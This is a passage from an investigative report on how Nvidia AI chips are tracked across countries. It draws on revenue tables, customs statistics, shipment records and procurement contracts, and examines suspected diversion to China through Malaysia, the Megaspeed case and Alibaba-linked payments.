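The gap between revenue by billing address and revenue by headquarters was just as wide in the quarter to July 2025, the last for which Nvidia reported a Singapore figure. Rogelberg puts that figure at $10.2 billion, or 22 percent of revenue. Nvidia's recalculated table for the quarter has only $0.96 billion in "Other", so more than $9 billion of the Singapore total must have come from American, Taiwanese or Chinese companies. Fortune (2025) cites Nvidia's statement that US-based customers provided 99 percent of the "controlled data center compute revenue" it billed to Singapore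 that quarter. This shows who bought most of the export-controlled chips, but not where they went.

Nvidia's Singapore subsidiary reported $117.8 billion of revenue in its accounts for the year to January 2026, according to Slashdot, including $13.6 billion from another Nvidia company. The other $104.2 billion was 48 percent of Nvidia's revenue and 72 percent more than the year before, which implies about $61 billion in that earlier year. Nvidia billed only $23.7 billion to Singapore addresses in the earlier year, less than half as much, so the subsidiary must also sell to customers with billing addresses in other countries. Its revenue therefore can't replace the Singapore billing figure that Nvidia used to report.

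### Taiwan: manufacturers buying for others

In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia's sales to Taiwan-based customers rose to $27.0 billion from $12.0 billion the quarter before, while its sales to US-based customers fell to $60.1 billion from $63.8 billion.

This probably reflects a change in who placed the orders rather than a sudden rush to build data centers in Taiwan. The largest American customer of the April quarter cut its direct purchases by at least $7.5 billion in the July quarter. It may have been a cloud company that began having Taiwanese manufacturers buy its chips, or a server maker that lost orders to Taiwanese rivals. In either case, the chips could have gone to the same data centers as before.

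Nvidia partly corrects for these intermediaries by estimating that end customers based in the United States and Europe accounted for 76 percent of its fiscal 2026 data center revenue from Taiwan-based companies. If that share still held in the July 2026 quarter and all $27.0 billion was data center revenue, about $20.5 billion of the purchases were for American and European customers and $6.5 billion for customers elsewhere.

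The estimate does not separate the United States from Europe, and Nvidia's note gives no method for it. A customer "based" in the United States may also install its servers elsewhere. If Microsoft put Taiwanese-built racks in a Malaysian data center, they would presumably count toward the 76 percent. Trade data is separate evidence that much of the equipment physically goes to the United States. Thailand Business News' *AI Hardware Boom Reshapes Global Trade as Taiwan Overtakes China* (2026) reports that Taiwan has passed mainland China as a supplier of goods to the United States because of AI hardware.

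### China: $7.9 billion against a forecast of zero

Nvidia's revenue from customers based in China and Hong Kong was $7.9 billion in the July 2026 quarter. Two months before the quarter ended, Nvidia had issued a forecast that assumed no data center compute revenue from China. Both figures can be right because the forecast excluded only data center compute, while the revenue figure includes everything Nvidia sells directly to these customers, wherever they take delivery.

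Nvidia does not break down the $7.9 billion, but its other figures limit what that total can include. Shipments of Hopper data center chips to China made up less than 1 percent of data center revenue, or under $0.9 billion, which leaves at least $7.0 billion. Nvidia's only revenue line outside data centers, Edge Computing, includes chips for PCs and workstations and brought in $7.2 billion worldwide. Chinese companies would have had to make 97 percent of those purchases to account for the remaining $7.0 billion, which is implausible because many PC and graphics card makers are based elsewhere.

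Some of the money, probably billions of dollars, must therefore have come from other data center products. These could include networking equipment, which the forecast did not cover, and hardware for use outside China. Lenovo, for example, is a Chinese company that sells computers and servers worldwide, and Nvidia would count Lenovo's direct purchases under China even if the finished machines went to Germany.

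The recent growth of the China line supports this reading. It rose by $3.3 billion from the April quarter to the July quarter, while worldwide Edge Computing revenue rose by only $0.8 billion. Even if Chinese companies accounted for all of that $0.8 billion and for the maximum possible Hopper shipments, about $1.6 billion of the increase would remain unexplained. They might have bought a larger share of the PC chips, but data center products are the more likely source.

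The revenue figure for China-based customers is an equally poor guide to Nvidia's licensed sales. It was $19.7 billion in fiscal 2026, but according to Nvidia, only about $60 million of its revenue came from licensed sales of the H20, a chip it designed to comply with US export rules. The $19.7 billion also includes H20s that Nvidia sold before the US began requiring a license for them in April 2025.

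Licensed sales of the more powerful H200 have been small too. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reported the first shipments in August. The Miami Herald, citing Reuters, reported in May that the US had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba and Tencent, and had licensed Lenovo and Foxconn as distributors. Foxconn is Taiwanese, so an H200 that reached Alibaba through Foxconn could appear in Nvidia's Taiwan revenue. In November Nvidia again left Chinese data center compute out of its forecast, according to secwatch.observer.

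### Official trade statistics

Governments publish figures based on the movement of goods. Customs agencies add up the declarations they receive and report monthly totals by product and partner country, usually without naming companies. Records of individual shipments are a separate source.

Almost every country classifies goods under the Harmonized System, a list of commodity codes that the World Customs Organization maintains. Countries share the first six digits of each code and can add more of their own. The codes mostly describe what an object is, not what people use it for. Heading 8471, for example, covers computers and their units. Its subheadings separate laptops from larger machines but don't separate servers that train AI models from servers that host websites.

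A chip can also change customs codes as it moves through the supply chain. It may leave a factory as an integrated circuit under heading 8542, travel on a circuit board as a computer part under 8473, and then cross another border inside a server under 8471. Adding the three headings together across countries will count the chip more than once, but using only one will miss some of the trade.

Unit values can help separate AI servers from ordinary ones. In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers seized 72 server units worth 52.9 million ringgit, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). That is roughly $176,000 each, far more than most ordinary servers cost. If a country's average import price under a server code rises sharply, it is probably importing more AI machines.

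But this only works if the declarations are honest. The paperwork for those 72 units described them as "computer components". Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes an October case in which senders declared servers as electric components. A falsely described server can end up under the wrong code, where analysts looking for AI hardware won't find it.

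Trade data can also mislead when declarations are honest. US licenses require H200s bound for China to pass through the United States for inspection, and Nvidia pays a 25 percent tariff when they enter the country. US import statistics can therefore include chips whose buyers are in China.

### Comparing exports with imports

A shipment between two countries should appear as an export in one country's statistics and an import in the other's. Comparing the two can reveal goods that one country failed to record.

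*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Juniewicz for Epoch AI, compares the two countries' records of server trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a gap of $3.2 billion.

Some difference is normal, because import values usually include freight and insurance, which export values leave out, and goods that leave in December may arrive in January. Neither comes close to explaining why one figure is six times the other.

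A more serious alternative explanation is that the two countries assign the same shipment to different partners. Importing countries commonly record where goods were made, while exporting countries record the last known destination. If a Malaysian-made server traveled to China through Hong Kong, China could record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia recorded an export to Hong Kong. An analyst could test this by checking whether Malaysia's server exports to Hong Kong and other transit points were large enough to account for the gap.

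The direction of the gap fits smuggling. A Malaysian exporter of restricted chips has a strong reason to disguise them, while the Chinese importer has had less reason because the restrictions were American. That may be changing, since Nvidia reports that the Chinese government has restricted purchases of the H200. If importers start to hide their chips too, the gap could shrink while smuggling continues. The trade data is good evidence that something went unrecorded, but it can't show how much of the $3.2 billion was AI chips.

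### Malaysia's imports

In April 2025, Malaysia reportedly imported $2.74 billion of graphics processing units (GPUs), the category that includes Nvidia's AI chips. The main explanations for such a large figure are local data centers, stockpiling and re-export.

Local data centers could plausibly have used that many chips. At $50,000 per GB200, the money would buy about 55,000 chips, which would need about 115 megawatts of IT power. At $30,000 per H100, it would buy about 91,000 chips, which would need about 133 megawatts. Either is less than a quarter of the power capacity of the Stargate campus in Abilene. A full year of imports at the same rate would be harder to use locally because it would require about 1.4 to 1.6 gigawatts of new capacity. Data centers on that scale should be visible in power contracts and satellite images.

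Stockpiling would help explain the timing. A US rule that would have limited AI chip exports to Malaysia and many other countries was due to take effect on May 15, 2025, and the Trump administration announced only days before that it would withdraw the rule, so buyers had good reason to take delivery in April. If they did, imports should have fallen in the following months, and some of the chips should have sat unused while data centers were under construction.

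Re-export does happen, and some of it is legal, as when a factory in Malaysia puts imported GPUs into servers and sells them abroad. As for illegal trade, Juniewicz's two-year gap is only slightly larger than the reported imports for this one month. Smugglers may have sent more through other countries or under false codes, so the gap is not an upper limit on smuggling. Still, local demand and early buying together seem more likely than smuggling to explain most of the April figure.

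Malaysia's headline export figures for 2026 do not show how many Nvidia chips passed through the country. Xinhua's *Malaysia's trade surplus hits record high in first 5 months* (2026) reports that electrical and electronics exports rose 39.7 percent to 382.89 billion ringgit, or about $92 billion, between January and May, and that semiconductor exports rose 61.6 percent. Both figures include exports from Malaysia's own large chip packaging and testing industry.

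In November 2026, Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. New US restrictions had taken effect the week before, and it was unclear whether the halt would be temporary. A long halt should appear in trade statistics as a drop, possibly a sharp one, in server shipments to those countries. It may not appear in Nvidia's revenue table, where chips that Dell buys count as American sales whether the finished servers go to Malaysia or Texas.

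## Customs records and bills of lading

Unlike national trade statistics, records of individual shipments often name the sender and recipient, along with a date and a description of the goods. Companies such as ImportGenius, Panjiva, Big Trade Data and Sayari gather these records from many countries and sell access to them. An investigator can search for "Nvidia" or "H100" and get a list of shipments.

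The trade databases combine bills of lading and customs records. The carrier issues a bill of lading to record what it is carrying and who should receive it, so the bill lists packages and weight but usually not price. A customs record contains the value and commodity code that the importer or exporter declared to the government. Sayari (2025) reports holding more than a billion records from over 70 jurisdictions, mostly from bills of lading. A database entry from either source may show a value and a code, but if the source was a bill of lading, the vendor may have estimated both.

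### What the United States makes public

Since 1984, US law has required the government to disclose certain information from ship manifests, the carriers' lists of cargo on board. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) compiles the import data daily and sells it at the cost of production. eCFR's *Information on vessel manifests and summary statistical reports* lists 22 items that CBP provides, including the names and addresses of the shipper (the sender), the consignee (the party due to receive the goods) and the "notify party", whom the carrier contacts on arrival. The list also includes the weight, piece count and description of the goods, but not their value or commodity code. For exports, CBP releases the shipper's name and the destination country but withholds the consignee's name, so the released data can't show who abroad received a server.

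They also cover only cargo carried by ship. A neighboring rule in the eCFR exempts from disclosure the cargo data that airlines, railroads and truckers send to CBP in advance, unless the data's owner agrees in writing to release it.

Panjiva and ImportGenius sued to get aircraft manifests too, and a drafting error gave them an argument. In July 1996 Congress extended the disclosure rule to any "vessel or aircraft manifest". Three months later it tried to replace "such manifest" with "a vessel manifest", but the July amendment had already removed "such manifest". The US Code on govinfo still contains the words "vessel vessel or aircraft manifest". The Second Circuit sided with the government in *Panjiva, Inc. v. United States Customs and Border Protection* (2020), holding that only the manifests of waterborne vessels have to be disclosed. William George, an analyst at ImportGenius, told The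 Intercept (2020) that airline lobbying had kept the air data private.

This is a serious gap for tracing AI hardware, because more than two thirds of AI-related trade by value went by air in 2025, according to IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association. AI-related goods made up 53.5 percent of the value of air cargo but only 7 percent of its volume, so they were worth about 15 times as much per unit of volume as other air cargo. By August 2026, demand for AI servers and other electronics was helping to keep air freight capacity from Taiwan tight, according to STAT Times.

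A server flown from Taiwan to Texas or trucked from a Mexican factory normally leaves no public US shipment record. Ships carried only about 9 percent of US imports from Mexico by value in 2019, according to Flaaen, Haberkorn and colleagues (2021) in *Bill of Lading Data in International Trade Research*.

Importers can also have their names removed from the ship data by sending CBP a certification, and they do not have to show that publicity would harm them. The certification hides the importer's name and address for two years, is renewable, and can cover all the importer's suppliers. CBP typically took 60 to 90 days to process these requests before it moved them online, according to International Trade Today.

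Companies can easily lose the protection by accident. It applies to a specific company name, so a firm that ships under several names must file for each. Flaaen and colleagues found that Walmart's recorded shipments were close to zero in most months but jumped briefly in 2007, in 2012 and at times between 2017 and 2021, probably because its requests had lapsed. A sudden jump in a company's recorded imports may therefore mean only that it missed a renewal.

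### How reliable the US data is

Flaaen and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board compared Panjiva's US import records with official statistics. Between 2009 and 2021, the number of containers in Panjiva's data closely tracked the Census Bureau's figure for the value of containerized imports. The records are therefore a good guide to the overall volume of container shipping, but they are much less complete for individual companies.

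| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of US import value that arrived by ship, 2019 | Nearly 50% |
| Records with no shipper identity | 20–35%, depending on the year |
| Records with no consignee identity | 8–35%, depending on the year |
| Records with no shipment value, 2021 | 68% |
| Shippers and consignees with a link to S&P's company database | 10–15% |
| Freight and logistics firms among the ten largest consignees, 2020 | 8 |

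Between 10 and 15 percent of firms in Panjiva carry an identification number that links them to financial data from S&P Global, Panjiva's owner. For the rest, an analyst has to match names by hand, and the same company may appear under different spellings, trade names and subsidiaries.

Even the values that do appear are mostly estimates. Panjiva multiplies the weight on the bill of lading by an average price from public trade data. This can undervalue AI servers, which cost far more than ordinary computers of the same weight. Panjiva's software also assigns the commodity codes, mainly from the description of the goods.

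Gaps in a company's record are normal too. Of the sender and recipient pairs that traded in both 2018 and 2019, 47 percent traded in only one or two months of 2019. A buyer of AI servers that disappears from the data for half a year may simply be between orders.

These results apply to US shipping. Malaysian and Vietnamese customs records normally include a declared value and product code, so analysts don't need the vendor's estimates, but they do have to rely on whoever filled in the form.

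### Which other countries' records are for sale

WRDS's *Panjiva*, a guide for academic users of the Panjiva database, puts the database's coverage at roughly 40 percent of world merchandise trade by value. The rest includes trade involving some of the most important places in the AI supply chain.

| Place | Company-level records |
|---|---|
| United States | Ship cargo only |
| Mainland China | In Panjiva for 2011 to 2018 only |
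| India | On sale from several vendors, despite a 2022 law against publishing them |
| Vietnam | In Panjiva, and in ImportGenius since July 2025 |
| Malaysia | Not on ImportGenius's public list, but ImportGenius has supplied some to journalists |
| Taiwan, Singapore, Hong Kong | Not on ImportGenius's list or among the places Panjiva names |

The Panjiva entries in the table come from WRDS and from S&P Global's *Essential Supply Chain Intelligence Starts With Panjiva*. The ImportGenius entries come from the company's help page and its announcement of new datasets (ImportGenius, 2025).

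Vendors may list records for sale that a government does not publish. In India, it is a crime to publish the value, classification or quantity of a shipment in a way that identifies the companies involved. The penalty, according to *Section 135AA of The Customs Act, 1962* on lawx.in, is up to six months in prison, a fine of up to 50,000 rupees, or both. Publication is legal if another law requires it or the company authorizes it. India's revenue secretary told Fortune India that the government introduced the ban because people were buying and selling trade data without permission.

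ImportGenius, Panjiva and Sayari all advertise Indian records, although according to a legal commentary at Mondaq, Indian trade data could no longer be obtained from private sources after the ban. The law may be hard to enforce against foreign vendors, or they may rely on older files. ImportGenius attributes its data to public records, customs agencies, trade databases and "proprietary sources". Buyers who don't know which of these supplied a record can't easily check whether it is complete and unaltered.

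A vendor's public list of countries can also understate what data it can get. According to Bellingcat's guide for investigators, *ImportGenius*, journalists may ask the company for data from countries not yet on its platform.

An outsider using shipment records may be able to find a $25 million delivery to a little-known company in Malaysia but not one of the same size to a hyperscaler in Texas. The records are therefore more useful for investigating exports to certain countries than for measuring who owns most of the world's chips.

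### One shipment, field by field

The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) reproduces a Malaysian import record obtained through ImportGenius. The importer, Speedmatrix, is a subsidiary of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials are investigating.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | June 27, 2024 |
| Importer (consignee) | Speedmatrix Sdn Bhd, Klang, Selangor, Malaysia |
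| Exporter (shipper) | Aivres Systems Inc, San Jose, California |
| Commodity code | 8471809000 |
| Description | A Kaytus model number, then "H800 80G MODULES*1" and a storage drive |
| Value | $25,416,423 |
| Route | Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur, by air |
| House bill number | W20202410610613 |

The shipment left the United States by air, so it would not appear in any US manifest. Analysts can see it only because a vendor obtained the record from the Malaysian side. They can often see a secretive country's exports the same way, through its trading partners' import records.

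The importer's name is useful, but the address on a customs form may be only a registered office, so it can't establish where the chips are running. Times reporters who went to this importer's address found a dilapidated storefront with a construction company's sign.

The exporter, Aivres, sells servers. Nvidia, the original source of the chips, does not appear as a party, so a search for Nvidia in the exporter field would miss this shipment.

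The first six digits of the code, 8471.80, cover computer units that don't fit the more specific categories. A complete server would normally belong under 8471.50, for processing units, so the code alone does not show what was in the boxes.

The description is the most valuable field because it identifies the chip as the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed for China and that the US later barred from sale there. The Times describes the goods as servers containing H800s. But the description breaks off in the middle of the storage drive's specification, and the record as printed doesn't give the number of servers.

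### From the record to a number of chips

The "*1" in the description most likely means that each server contains one module. It can't be the count for the whole shipment, because $25.4 million is far too much for one H800, or even for a module of eight, which would come to $3.2 million per chip. The analyst therefore has to estimate the number of chips from the value.

At $30,000 per chip, the shipment would contain about 850 chips. This estimate counts the entire value as chips, although the servers also include processors, memory and storage. If a complete server with eight chips cost $300,000, the shipment would contain about 85 servers, or 680 chips.

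A court case gives a lower price. According to The Wire China, Hao Global bought 60 H100 baseboards from Lenovo for $10.8 million in 2024. A baseboard is a circuit board that connects up to eight GPUs, so the price was at least $22,500 per chip. At $22,500 per chip, the Speedmatrix shipment would contain about 1,130 chips, but this comparison is less suitable because baseboards lack much of what a complete server includes. A fair estimate is 700 to 850 chips, though anything from 600 to 1,100 is possible.

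The Lenovo order also shows why the unit of quantity matters. An analyst who read the quantity of 60 as a chip count could undercount the chips by a factor of eight. With 72-chip racks, the same mistake would make the count 72 times too low. Bills of lading add another risk because their quantities often refer to crates or pallets.

Some shipment descriptions are easier to use because they give the number of chips. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), a report by an open-source investigation group, identifies six shipments, worth $642,060 in total, of A100 and H100 chips to two Chinese companies. Etron Vietnam, for instance, sent "8x" and "16x" A100s to a Hong Kong company in 2024. Those two entries total 24 chips, which an analyst can check against the declared values.

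Double counting is a common risk. Trade data in that investigation also shows A100s reaching Vietnam from Nvidia's Singapore branch by way of Taiwan. If some of them later went to Hong Kong, the import and export records would both be genuine, but adding them would count those chips twice. Flaaen and colleagues found that true duplicates were a smaller problem. Only a small share of US records had the same bill number as another record, and some of those had different arrival dates, so they may have been separate deliveries.

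Logistics companies cause a different error because they often combine cargo from several clients. The logistics company gives each client a "house" bill, while the carrier gives the logistics company a "master" bill for the whole load. In a database built from master bills, the logistics company can appear as the recipient. Expeditors International, for example, was listed as the largest US consignee in 2020, with about 5 percent of container volume, although it was handling the goods for its clients.

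Vague descriptions hide shipments from keyword searches. A search for "Nvidia" would not have found the seized Malaysian servers that were declared as "computer components". A search can also return irrelevant goods, such as a cable or cooling part for an H100 server. The declared value helps to exclude these, but someone who describes a server falsely has reason to give a false value too, since $300,000 for a box of components would attract attention.

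### What C4ADS found

C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used shipment records in a study of how restricted Nvidia chips reach China. The study, which C4ADS (2026) published on September 9, draws on Southeast Asian trade data, Chinese government records and corporate data. (The corporate data concerns Megaspeed's ownership.)

C4ADS identified 50 export shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs to Hong Kong and mainland China in trade data from 2023 to 2025. The shipments went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia and were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each. At $30,000 per chip, that would be roughly 450 chips, or more if many were older, cheaper models such as the A100. All Eyes on Wagner may have reported some of the same shipments, so adding the two totals could count them twice.

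To find buyers inside China, C4ADS examined procurement contracts from July 1, 2025, to January 15, 2026. Universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips for 11.94 million renminbi, or about $1.7 million. The buyers were in Beijing, Shanghai, Xiamen, Kunming, Changchun and Nanjing. Many of the chips were part of large orders for other equipment, and regional resellers with no established license to sell Nvidia products often handled the sales. C4ADS says it used a similar approach in 2024, when it helped The New York Times identify 12 state-affiliated Chinese buyers.

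A contract is better evidence of the final user than a shipping record because it names an institution and often a purpose. But the four examples in C4ADS's July 2026 fact sheet, *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, vary in strength. The clearest is a contract that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, awarded for four A100s. A Peking University order lists an export-controlled Nvidia network switch but no Nvidia GPU. Minzu University bought a "facial recognition server", but the fact sheet does not name its chips.

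In the fourth example, Shanghai Maritime University issued a tender for two A800 chips and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards but had not yet awarded the contract. If the 56 chips included those 12, only 44 had been bought. The total probably includes few gaming cards, because the average price was about $30,000 and gaming cards cost far less than data center chips.

#### Is it an undercount?

C4ADS believes its findings "almost certainly understate the true volume of diverted chips". The procurement search covered only about six months, and C4ADS counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the available documents. It also argues that finding such cases in open records at all indicates a larger problem.

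The first two reasons are strong. The count misses shipments labeled "server" instead of "H100" and shipments through countries whose records C4ADS did not have. The Hao Global baseboards went from New York to Singapore and then Hong Kong, a route outside the three countries in the C4ADS trade findings. That order alone could have held 480 chips, about as many as all 50 shipments combined, assuming a price of $30,000 per chip.

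Estimates from other kinds of evidence are higher still. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e were smuggled to China through 2025. At $30,000 per chip, the shipments and university purchases that C4ADS found would amount to roughly 500 chips, less than 0.2 percent of the low end of that range. The low end is based on indictments and investigative reporting, so it is largely separate from the C4ADS search.

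The argument from open records is weaker. Visible cases could be a small part of the total, or most of it if the people involved did little to hide. Only a comparison with independent evidence, such as court cases, can show which is true. The C4ADS count would be more complete than it seems if most of the shipments in later indictments had already appeared in the trade data, or if a broader search, over more years and product names, mainly returned shipments C4ADS already had.

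Some of the cases may also not be diversion. A procurement contract shows when a university bought a chip but not when the chip entered China. The A100 was legal to export there until October 2022 and the A800 until October 2023, so a reseller could have supplied either from old stock. A shipment to Hong Kong might have been a return, a repair, or on its way to a buyer in another country. Such errors would reduce the number of confirmed violations, but the total would overcount all smuggling only if Epoch AI's estimate were also several hundred times too high.

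Cases have continued to appear in procurement records since the period C4ADS covered. In October 2026, a Chinese university with close military ties bought Nvidia H200s despite being on a US export blacklist, according to AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). Selling the H200 to China always required a license, so stock from before the restrictions can't explain the purchase.

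## Resellers and chips that leave the recorded chain

A Chinese university can't order a restricted chip from Nvidia, so purchases like those in the procurement records have to go through other companies. Nvidia sells most of its data center GPUs through distributors, system integrators, cloud companies and regional partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. Most of these companies do ordinary business, unlike front companies, which hide the real buyer.

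| Type of company | What it does | What it usually knows about the next buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Distributor | Buys in bulk and supplies other sellers | The company that placed the order, but often not that company's customer |
| System integrator | Combines servers, networking and storage into a working system, often at the customer's site | The customer and the site, at least until installation is complete |
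| Reseller | Sells finished equipment | Who paid, and which user the buyer declared |
| Front company | Buys in its own name for someone who stays off the paperwork | The real buyer, whose identity it hides from the seller |

These roles can overlap. A genuine cloud company acts as a front if it orders servers for its own data center and secretly passes them to someone else.

Server makers are also intermediaries, and their accounts can show a surge in sales without identifying the buyers. One example is NationGate, the only company in Southeast Asia that assembles Nvidia's GPUs into AI servers, according to Fortune (2025). Its sales rose 720 percent in 2024, to 5.3 billion ringgit (roughly $1.2 billion).

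### How far a seller can see

A seller has a contract with its own buyer but usually has no right to see the contracts further down the chain, so it relies on what the buyer declares about them. Intermediaries also have a commercial reason to keep their customers' names from suppliers, who might otherwise sell to those customers directly.

Lenovo's sale to Hao Global shows that a customer's declarations can be unreliable. According to The Wire China, a man named Hsu initially agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100 and H200 chips from Lenovo through Hao Global for about $160 million. Lenovo called it a standard domestic sale and said the customer had falsified its identity, paperwork and compliance assurances. Nothing in the court documents indicates that Lenovo took part in the smuggling.

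Nvidia is often a step further back in the supply chain than Lenovo was. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that smuggled chips came from "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia's customer note covers only the first of those three companies.

But Nvidia can look further down the chain when it has a reason to. It inspected Megaspeed's data centers, even though Megaspeed got most of its Nvidia hardware in Malaysia from another company. In May 2025, US investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, so they evidently expected it to have some. The complexity of the supply chain is a good reason why Nvidia can't name every final user, but it doesn't adequately explain missing a problem at a customer buying billions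 of dollars of its hardware.

Individual employees may also know more than their company discloses. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including one from Nvidia and two from Supermicro, with illegally exporting AI servers to China, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026).

### Megaspeed's owners and suppliers

Megaspeed began in 2023, when the Chinese gaming company 7Road split off its Singapore operation. The New York Times found that 7Road's owners include the Chinese central government and several local governments. Megaspeed's chip purchases would have been illegal if it had still been a Chinese subsidiary after the split.

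On paper, Megaspeed belongs to a shell company owned by James Tan, its Singaporean director. A Times reporter who went to the shell company's address found an accounting firm whose employees did not know how to reach Tan. A human resources manager at Megaspeed said that most of its directors were based in China and most of its clients were Chinese. Nvidia's compliance team nevertheless concluded that the company had "no China shareholders".

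C4ADS examined Megaspeed's ownership and described a web of ultimate beneficial owners, the people who stand to gain from a company whether or not they are its registered owners. It said they "may have ties" to China. The register and the C4ADS findings give good reason to doubt that Tan is the only person with a significant interest in Megaspeed, but they do not establish that a Chinese company controlled it.

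Megaspeed's main supplier in Malaysia was Aivres, the California server maker in the shipment record examined earlier. The corporate data company WireScreen identifies Aivres as the American subsidiary of Inspur, a large Chinese server maker. In 2023, the United States put Inspur on its Entity List, a register of companies that American firms may not supply without a license. Legal experts told the Times that Aivres could still buy Nvidia chips freely because it was an American company. Sales to Aivres would therefore have counted as American in Nvidia's headquarters table, although Aivres had a Chinese parent and the servers went to Malaysia.

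### From $2 billion of imports to $4.6 billion

The Times found in Malaysian customs records from ImportGenius that Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology between June 2024 and June 2025, worth nearly $2 billion. About half of that arrived in the first three months.

Bloomberg later counted at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing about 136,000 GPUs, between Megaspeed's launch in 2023 and November 2025, according to Crypto News Navigator. The count used Malaysian and Indonesian customs records compiled by Big Trade Data. It doesn't conflict with the smaller Times figure, which covers one country and a shorter period.

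Bloomberg's value and chip count are consistent with each other. They work out to an average of about $33,800 per chip. Thairath Online, covering the same investigation, reports that more than half of the chips were Blackwells. If Blackwells cost $45,000 each and made up half the total, the other chips would have averaged about $22,600, close to what Hao Global paid for H100s on baseboards.

If a fleet of 136,000 chips were half GB200s and half H100s, it would amount to about 240,000 H100e, nearly half the computing power of the Stargate campus in Abilene in March 2026, and would need about 240 megawatts of IT power. Yet in October 2025 Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, told the Times that Megaspeed was running "a small commercial cloud". Either his description was very inaccurate or Nvidia had seen only part of the hardware.

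### The chips Nvidia did not see

Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia saw when it checked the data centers, according to Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*. Smuggling is one possible explanation for the gap, but there are others.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | A US official found boxed hardware at a Malaysian site in September 2024 | A full count of the boxes, compared with their arrival dates |
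| Delay | Bloomberg's total runs to November 2025, so some chips may have arrived after Nvidia's checks | Shipment dates after the last inspection |
| Undisclosed sites | Megaspeed had several foreign subsidiaries and data center projects | Leases and power contracts at other addresses |
| Double counting | The total combines two countries' import records | Matching shipments from Malaysia to Indonesia |
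| Diversion | Megaspeed did not want Nvidia to check every box | Export records, or the same hardware turning up in China |

Recently delivered servers could plausibly still be in storage. Huang testified that customers often keep servers in boxes for weeks or months before setting them up. But by that account, servers that arrived in mid-2024 should have been running by late 2025. Boxed servers also worry inspectors because they are easy to move.

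Delay probably explains fewer of the missing chips. The Times found that Megaspeed had stopped receiving advanced Nvidia chips by late July 2025, and Nvidia visited again in October. Few of them could have arrived after that visit unless shipments resumed.

An undisclosed site would not have to be enormous, since 20,000 chips would need about 30 to 40 megawatts, which one large data center could supply. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) reports that Megaspeed's 2024 accounts list seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets. Nvidia may not have known about all of the related companies. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), Huang said Nvidia was learning about Megaspeed's possible affiliates from the media.

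Megaspeed may have resisted inspection to hide diversion, or to keep an inspector from learning whom the chips were for. US officials suspected that some of the chips had gone on to China but told the Times they had no conclusive evidence. The gap is a good reason to demand a full inventory, but we can't tell from it how many of the missing chips, if any, left Southeast Asia.

### Alibaba's payments

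Bloomberg identified the Chinese technology company Alibaba as a tenant at many of Megaspeed's sites. Chinese companies could generally rent chips outside China lawfully at the time, but the United States restricted buying chips on a Chinese company's behalf. Megaspeed could therefore have broken the rules even if none of its chips went to China.

Citing corporate records, Cheong and Liang report that Speedmatrix pledged equipment to Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that Alibaba owns, under an agreement dated June 18, 2024. Apex could claim the equipment if Speedmatrix failed to meet certain obligations. The $25.4 million shipment of H800 servers came nine days later. The pledge was still active in November 2026.

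Reuters reviewed internal Megaspeed records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, covering $13.3 billion of contracts for restricted Nvidia hardware, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). The records include a $2.12 billion refundable deposit from Apex for 615 computing systems and a $1.52 billion order for 440 Blackwell systems. They also include an $804 million order for GB300 hardware from an Inspur-linked supplier, according to Stanciuc's *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* (2026).

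The Apex entries average about $3.45 million per system, close to the price of a rack with 72 Blackwell chips. If all 1,055 systems were such racks, they would contain about 76,000 chips, or about 192,000 H100e. That chip count is similar to the number of Blackwells in Bloomberg's import count, so Apex may have paid for most of them. However, this inference rests only on the price. The two entries also amend the same agreement and could overlap, and they record orders, which don't prove that the systems were delivered.

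The documents do not identify the final users of the computing power or show any hardware reaching China. Their $13.3 billion also can't be added to the import total, because it includes deposits, data center agreements and loans as well as equipment orders. Some chips could be counted twice, once in a customer's deposit and again in Megaspeed's order to a supplier.

*Alibaba, Megaspeed's backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Times traced in November 2026 how Megaspeed ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba, which also co-founded a laboratory with ties to China's military. Alibaba called this "groundless". It also said that Apex had never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions.

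### What Nvidia knew, and what it said

Huang's Senate testimony changed the meaning of Nvidia's earlier statements about Megaspeed. Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list in June 2025. In October, Rizzo said that Nvidia's inspectors "found no evidence of diversion" at Megaspeed, and Nvidia confirmed that Megaspeed had placed no orders for months but did not explain why.

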